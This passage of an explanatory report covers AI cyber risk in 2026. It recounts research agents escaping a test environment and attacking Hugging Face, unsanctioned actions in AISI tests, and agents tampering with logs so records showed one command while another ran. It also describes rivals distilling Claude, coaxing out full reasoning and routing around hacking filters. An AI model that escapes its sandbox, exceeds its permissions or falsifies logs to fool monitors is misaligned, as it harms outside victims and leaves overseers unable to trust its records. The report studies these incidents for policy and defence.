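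Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but developers run so many tests that rare failures still happen. The count also includes only failures found in a review of old records. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not amount to a pattern across the industry. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it is not a count of break-ins.

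The case involving government websites was less serious. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, OpenAI said that its models did not obtain SEC credentials or private information and did not compromise the systems. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack remained the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen. The October cases come from Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which gives few details. The problem is not limited to two firms. Agents from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents, with three companies affected in Google's case, and another incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

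In a July test, AISI ran agents with live internet access 122 times and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent. Because the agents already had internet access, the result doesn't show whether they could escape from a sandbox. The 8 percent also shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in. The test does suggest that a developer who gives agents an open connection should expect some of them to misuse it.

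### The official response

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is running the main investigation. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry as saying that it began before OpenAI's July disclosure. By that account, the Hugging Face attack did not prompt the investigation, though it has probably given the agency more to examine.

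In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that demands to other organisations will follow. The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

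Consumer protection law is poorly suited to this problem. It forbids companies from treating people unfairly or misleading them, for example about what a product can do. The main victim in July was another technology company, and the model that did most of the damage was not a product. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. But OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a rule about instructions doesn't settle how careful a company must be when it runs a tool that may go beyond its instructions.

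### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

People often mention another story alongside these incidents, but it belongs to a different category. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. After *The Economist* quoted the remark, people on social media turned it into a report that AI had hacked the NSA.

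The reported breach of the NSA by Anthropic's Mythos was an authorised drill in which government testers attacked their own networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. He regretted leaving out those caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

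A weaker version of the claim has some support. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, the model found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Finding vulnerabilities is much less than controlling almost every classified system, and without a published result, outsiders can't know how far the testers got. The story is secondhand evidence that a closed model can be very useful to skilled people attacking well-defended networks. It isn't evidence about whether Anthropic can contain its agents, because these agents had permission.

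### What keeping the models closed changed

Closed weights did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during testing. A developer of open-weight models with an equally insecure sandbox could have had the same accident.

Once OpenAI knew, it was able to stop its models. It began halting the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Finding every copy took more than a week even inside a single company, and nobody could do it for a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

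OpenAI also held the logs, so it could give METR about 1.2 million entries from the message board and some 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning. These logs revealed what the agents were trying to do. But agents had developed a way to make a record show one command while they ran another, and METR found signs of this in at least 96 of the records, about 7 percent. All the cases it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while METR says that the agents altered outputs in the records it was given. They may both be right about different logs, but a developer that relies on its records to catch misbehaving agents needs to know whether the tampering affected those records.

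Everyone outside OpenAI depended on what the company chose to tell them. Hugging Face had a server name as a clue but did not learn who had attacked it until OpenAI made contact. METR could describe the agents' behaviour but had agreed not to examine how OpenAI's safeguards had performed or how well the company had investigated. OpenAI let METR print thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

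OpenAI's public account also changed over time. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate. Dubach doesn't consider this a failure as long as the company dates and explains its corrections. That is fair, but readers still have to wait for the company under investigation to correct its own account.

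If the research model had instead been available for download in June, OpenAI's test would have gone much the same way, but other people could also have been running the model, presumably most of them in weaker sandboxes than OpenAI's. If one of those users' agents had broken into Hugging Face, the logs would have been on that user's machine. The user might not have noticed the break-in, or might have had good reason to keep quiet about it, and no developer could have seen the activity, matched the stolen credentials and called the victim. However, the attack on Hugging Face depended partly on the number of agents, and few users could afford to run tens of thousands at once.

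How a model is set up also matters. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task more than 100 times as often under its research-style setup as they did with the instructions and software it uses for Codex, its coding product. A closed developer can require the safer setup for every customer. Someone who downloads the weights could copy that setup or leave it out, as OpenAI itself did in July.

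Open weights would have helped in one respect, by letting outsiders run the research model to investigate why the agents behaved as they did. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. Outsiders therefore had to rely on old records. With the model, they might have repeated the test with the impossible tasks removed or the message board closed to see whether the attack still happened. METR has since asked developers to let independent investigators run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. A developer could allow this without publishing the weights, but while the weights are closed, the developer decides whether to allow it.

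## Check whether closed weights stay secret

Keeping a model closed prevents the misuse of downloaded weights only until someone steals them, because a thief can use them as freely as a downloader could. Theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

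### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They range from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. The chance of success depends heavily on the attacker. RAND estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

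RAND therefore defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
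| 3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

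The main change from level 3 to level 4 is that the developer stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at the most sensitive points. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the storage system's only outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second. Copying them would take more than eleven days, which gives staff time to notice. If software sets that limit, an intruder who knows of a flaw that the software's makers haven't found may be able to raise it. At level 4, hardware sets the limit. Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them.

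Level 5 removes the connection, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. Engineers can now work from a first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

The upper levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

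### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. The newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. The same week, the NSA warned about AI companies' discoveries in breaking encryption, and those discoveries gave foreign spies another reason to want the models.

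Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this is well below what they would need against China.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that countering advanced state hackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reply.

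Anthropic had already admitted most of this in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that can chain several unknown flaws together. Anthropic says no leading developer meets that standard. The report lists ten controls on the company's weights, such as approval by two people and limits on outgoing data, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which.

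The newspaper's rating is therefore believable for Anthropic, since a company has little reason to understate its own security. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and comes mostly from Rosen and the two unnamed sources. The July 2026 incident adds some evidence, because OpenAI's own agents broke into its research systems and reached a store of passwords and keys. The agents weren't looking for the weights, but a spy with the same access could have looked for them.

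A low rating does not mean that anyone has stolen a model. According to newmoney's *Financial Times*, the assessments judge how well the companies could resist an attack and do not report a successful theft. Still, the lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

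Stolen access is easier to deal with than stolen weights because the developer can revoke it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks the key worked on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is, and nobody reached the weights.

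### What stronger security would cost

Researchers at an AI company constantly use the weights to retrain models, test them and look for ways to run them faster, so restricting access slows their work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. At level 5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

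Isolation also conflicts with selling the model, since customers reach it over the internet. RAND suggested developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only a few kinds of operation on them. It expected some of the work for level 5 to take years.

OpenAI took smaller steps in 2025. It kept internal systems offline unless they had approval to connect, limited employees to projects they had clearance for, and introduced biometric checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company said no particular incident had prompted the changes.

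If only one developer accepts slower research, it risks falling behind its competitors, so leaving the decision to each company will probably produce too little security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that governments should require the labs to do more. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security specialists with the labs. Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

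### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends requests to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

US companies object to rivals secretly distilling their models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). That same month, in a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of free-riding on its investments, according to The Tech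 Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

Anthropic reported larger numbers in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The report names seven Chinese developers in all.

These developers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in full, then used the text to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges with it as training material. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

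Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.AI, set out to copy hacking skills from other companies' models. Its researchers turned public records of vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. They first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because Anthropic's filters on hacking requests spoiled the results. They then chose models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. They collected attempts at the exercises from another US developer's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. A developer's filters can therefore stop rivals from copying its own model's hacking skills, but rivals can get similar skills from whichever company filters least.

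Most of these details come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It can count requests on its own servers, but outsiders can't check the internet addresses and account data it used to identify the senders. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee offers some support, citing federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from US models. The committees, which want penalties for this, conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on such distillation. That may overstate its role, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also benefited from China's expansion of computing power and from openly published weights, according to The Tech Portal. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's earlier accusations when The Decoder reported them in 2025.

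The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability a rival has gained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already harvested. Distillation trains a new model only on the answers its developer has collected, without copying the closed model's weights. The developer still needs a good model to start from and the computing power to train it.

But Anthropic's own research found that distilling a leading model's reasoning can help another model become dangerous at hacking, even when the collected answers contain little about hacking. A model distilled from Claude does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

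Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training by having another model shorten and paraphrase some of the text in which Claude explains its work. When Anthropic trained models on the altered answers, the models' gains in coding and hacking were clearly smaller. Still, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The company counts an attack as successful if it obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement. Alibaba's exchanges numbered about 15,000 times that. Even if some exchanges were only part of a transcript, Anthropic would have to block nearly all such traffic to keep a rival below the 10,000-transcript threshold.

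Training methods can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation, so a developer can't lock them away like a file.

### Who gains from a theft

A spy service that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. It can use the model without safeguards while the developer still believes that only approved customers have access. Utilities get no warning to fix their systems quickly, and defenders gain no new tool. An open release gives the model to criminals and amateurs as well as spies, but defenders also get it, and everyone knows when it was released.

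A Chinese developer can secretly train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. If it then publishes its weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, some of the closed model's ability becomes available to everyone. But Anthropic's risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, argues that defences against distillation and stricter customer checks make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

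Whether theft or open release is worse for infrastructure depends on which attackers are more worrying. The states most able to defeat level 3 security include some that can already attack power and water systems. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. A stolen model would mainly let these states attack more targets at once with fewer specialists. An open release would help criminal groups that lack those specialists more than it would help these states.

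Level 3 security is therefore worth having if the main concern is crime, because it should keep the weights from most criminals. It gives much less assurance against sabotage by a state such as China. A thief could also sell or publish the weights. Criminals would then get them too, without the safety tests or advance warning that a developer can provide before an open release.

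## Measure how far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Attackers who can't steal a closed model or get around its safeguards can wait for an open-weight model that hacks equally well. The open-closed lag is the length of that wait. In July 2026 AISI estimated it at four to seven months, and in September the US government's testers put it at about four months. Both estimates come from comparing models' scores on hacking exercises, so they depend on which exercises are used.

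### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest exercises test one skill at a time. A model might have to break a weak encryption scheme, work out what a program does without seeing its source code, or break into a website. AISI sorts its single-skill exercises by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it used for its estimate, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and 8 require more than ten years of security experience. The other 44 fall in between.

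Exploit-building tests require a model to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's agents were taking one such test, ExploitGym, when they broke into Hugging Face. Another, ExploitBench, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gives credit for 16 separate achievements, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code in the program, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A model that only crashes the browser has proved that the flaw is real, but an attacker could do little with the crash.

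Simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges, show whether a model can complete an entire attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI counts how many steps it completes.

### How AISI turns scores into months

AISI looked for closed models that scored about the same as a leading open-weight model, then counted the months between the releases. For example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the 70 single-skill tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag was four months.

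| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with the nearest result | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per task, and the same models matched each other.

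AISI's range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the network test, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI's range does not describe open-weight models in general, but it is the right one for judging risk because attackers can choose the strongest open-weight model.

The lag was longer in 2025. AISI internally tested open-weight models released between January and September that year and found them 6 to 10 months behind. In US government tests on Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The gap has probably narrowed since, but AISI's 2026 estimate covers only two open-weight models, too few to predict how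 much further it will narrow.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues report that, within ExploitGym's two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 completed 15 tasks in the intended way and Mythos Preview completed 157. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, four months after that model's release, but was far less capable than the best closed models of the day. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

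### Why the network test gives a longer lag

An attack on a network has many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. If an attack has 32 steps and failed steps can't be retried, a model that succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time will finish about half of its attacks, while one that succeeds 95 percent of the time will finish about a fifth. The two would score almost the same on a test of single skills. Real agents can retry, which reduces this effect, but they also have to keep track of what they have found and follow a plan.

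GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long attack. AISI also has far fewer simulated networks than single-skill tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

The network test, though, is closer to what an infrastructure attacker has to do. The intruder at Monterrey's water company was already inside the office network and still had to find and cross the gateway to the pumps. A model that can write a good exploit but gets stuck after eleven steps would need a person to take over. The seven-month figure therefore deserves at least as much attention as the four-month one, even though it rests on less data.

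### What each attempt costs

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A network attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On single-skill tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

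For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help with steps the model sometimes completes, because one success may be enough, but not with steps it can't do at all.

These prices are for models run by a hosting company. An attacker who wants to run the model without one needs a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights, which would fill the memory of about ten 80 GB chips even at one byte each.

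### Putting different tests on one scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, calculates the lag differently. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success, p, depends only on the difference between them:

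p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If an open-weight model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a closed model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91 percent chance.

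CAISI plots these ratings against release dates and draws a straight line through the best US models of their time. An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date the line reached its rating and its own release. For GLM-5.2, CAISI named Opus 4.6 as the model with similar hacking ability, which gives a lag of four months. AISI got the same answer with a different set of tasks, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual test.

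With this method, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests. But a single rating doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of CAISI's capture-the-flag problems, not far below Claude Opus 4.8's 48 percent. It trailed further on ExploitBench, where it scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3 finishes the network once

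Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test of hacking a network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models that had finished the network did so in six and seven out of ten.

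The single success matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A small water utility's office network may be this vulnerable.

Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers could run only some of their usual exercises because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall rating on ExploitBench alone. The rating is therefore less certain than GLM-5.2's.

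### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. It also says the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises, although the card calls the ability "emergent", which makes it sound accidental.

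Z.ai compared the model with its predecessor and with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

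GLM-5.3 was well behind both closed models on the tests that require a working exploit, although the lag could seem to have disappeared going by CyberGym alone. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and it no longer separates the leading models well because they all score in the low eighties. Reproducing a crash is also much easier than finding a new flaw that matters. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 crashes, only 9 of which proved to be zero-days when people checked them.

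Z.ai also affected the ExploitGym scores by adjusting the time limits for how fast each model usually produces text. It assumed 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much in the same two hours. That speed would help an attacker in a hurry, but it means the scores reflect speed as well as skill.

It is also unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai tested. The model card lists Fable 5 "with fallback", while Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute the same scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. If the safeguards were on, they may have lowered Anthropic's scores and made GLM-5.3 look closer to Anthropic's model than it was.

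**CAISI's estimate.** On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking and put it about four months behind the US frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This is consistent with Z.ai's own test, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57 percent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced four months before GLM-5.3. Z.ai and CAISI scored the benchmark slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.

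*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the model, shows the closest match. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference small enough to be chance. On a private Anthropic test of 100 tasks, where the model had to take control of which instructions a program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero on that test, as did Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

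These percentages look low because they measure success per attempt. When Cheng and colleagues counted flaws instead, Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution at least once on 21 of the 41. For an attacker who can retry many times, the number of flaws eventually exploited matters more, while the success rate per attempt determines how much each exploit costs.

However, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Z.ai reports 105 successes for GLM-5.3 in the two-hour version, compared with the 157 that Cheng and colleagues reported for Mythos Preview on a slightly larger set of tasks. GLM-5.3's result falls between those of the closed models of February and April, so on this test it lags by between four and six months.

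Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of a user who opened a malicious web page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model turned them into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. These cases show that an open-weight model can do more than solve prepared exercises. But the researchers were experts who knew where to direct it, and Kumari describes individual successes without saying how many attempts failed.

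Irregular, the company that ran the test environment from which Claude models reached real organisations, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, move between machines and recover when something failed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Measuring the lag would require closed models' scores on the same scenarios, but the comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 is further behind in long attacks than in building exploits. AISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

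### Who did the testing

Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 and benefits from high scores. Anthropic sells a competing model and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it also benefits if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous. Neither had a reason to underestimate it. Irregular has worked for Anthropic. CAISI sells no products, but it tests Chinese models under a US government plan, and the commerce secretary used its 2025 results on DeepSeek to warn against relying on foreign AI. A political interest in showing that China is behind would raise CAISI's estimate of the lag.

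Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's, even though the two have different reasons to exaggerate. The weights of Z.ai's model are public, so other laboratories can repeat the tests on it without Z.ai's permission, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat the tests on Mythos Preview.

### What can make the lag misleading

**Memorized code.** Models are trained on public code, including many of the programs that testers use. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, without working out why the change is dangerous. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some of them the model had already found the flaw. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code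 even when Irregular told it not to. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model's weights.

Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory probably inflates the scores of both groups. If open-weight models rely on memory more than closed ones do, the lag would look shorter than it is, but Irregular's results don't show whether they do. Memory is also of some use to real attackers, since much infrastructure runs on open source software, though it would be less useful against a utility's custom programs.

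CAISI tested the US models without their safety filters to measure the most they could do, and some of those models were available only to vetted users. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a closed model with its filters on, and those filters may block the requests that produced the high score. For that criminal, GLM-5.3 could be the better hacking tool even though CAISI measured it as months behind. The four-month gap is more useful as a measure of how far ahead trusted users were.

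**Elicitation** means getting the best performance out of a model, with better instructions, tools or extra training. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The limit on how much text a model may use also matters. When AISI tested closed models on The Last Ones, they kept getting further as it raised that limit.

The underestimate could be larger for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train it further. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 from the base of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only as published, which is how most people would use it, but a well-funded group could have started from the same weights and tried to improve the model's hacking before August. Few groups have Z.ai's staff and computing power, so this is mainly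 a concern with states.

**No active defenders.** The Last Ones has no security staff, none of the usual defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also designed it so that it can be completed. These conditions help all the models, so they inflate the number of completed steps more than they distort the lag between open and closed models. Active defenders could still change the order of the models if some set off more alarms than others. Completing The Last Ones is not evidence that a model can cause physical damage, because the exercise simulates an office network with no industrial equipment attached.

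### Which dates to count from

The lag also depends on when the count starts. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview internally before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never publicly released. The lag is therefore longer than AISI's or CAISI's figures if it is counted from the day a closed developer first has an ability, though outsiders can't measure how much longer. Open-weight developers also have their models before release, though GLM-5.3 was announced only about two weeks before its weights were released.

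After an open release, the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out, because the released model does not improve unless someone trains it further. If nobody had released a better one after GLM-5.2, the four-month lag would have grown to six months by August. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 likewise describes the lag only as of September 2026.

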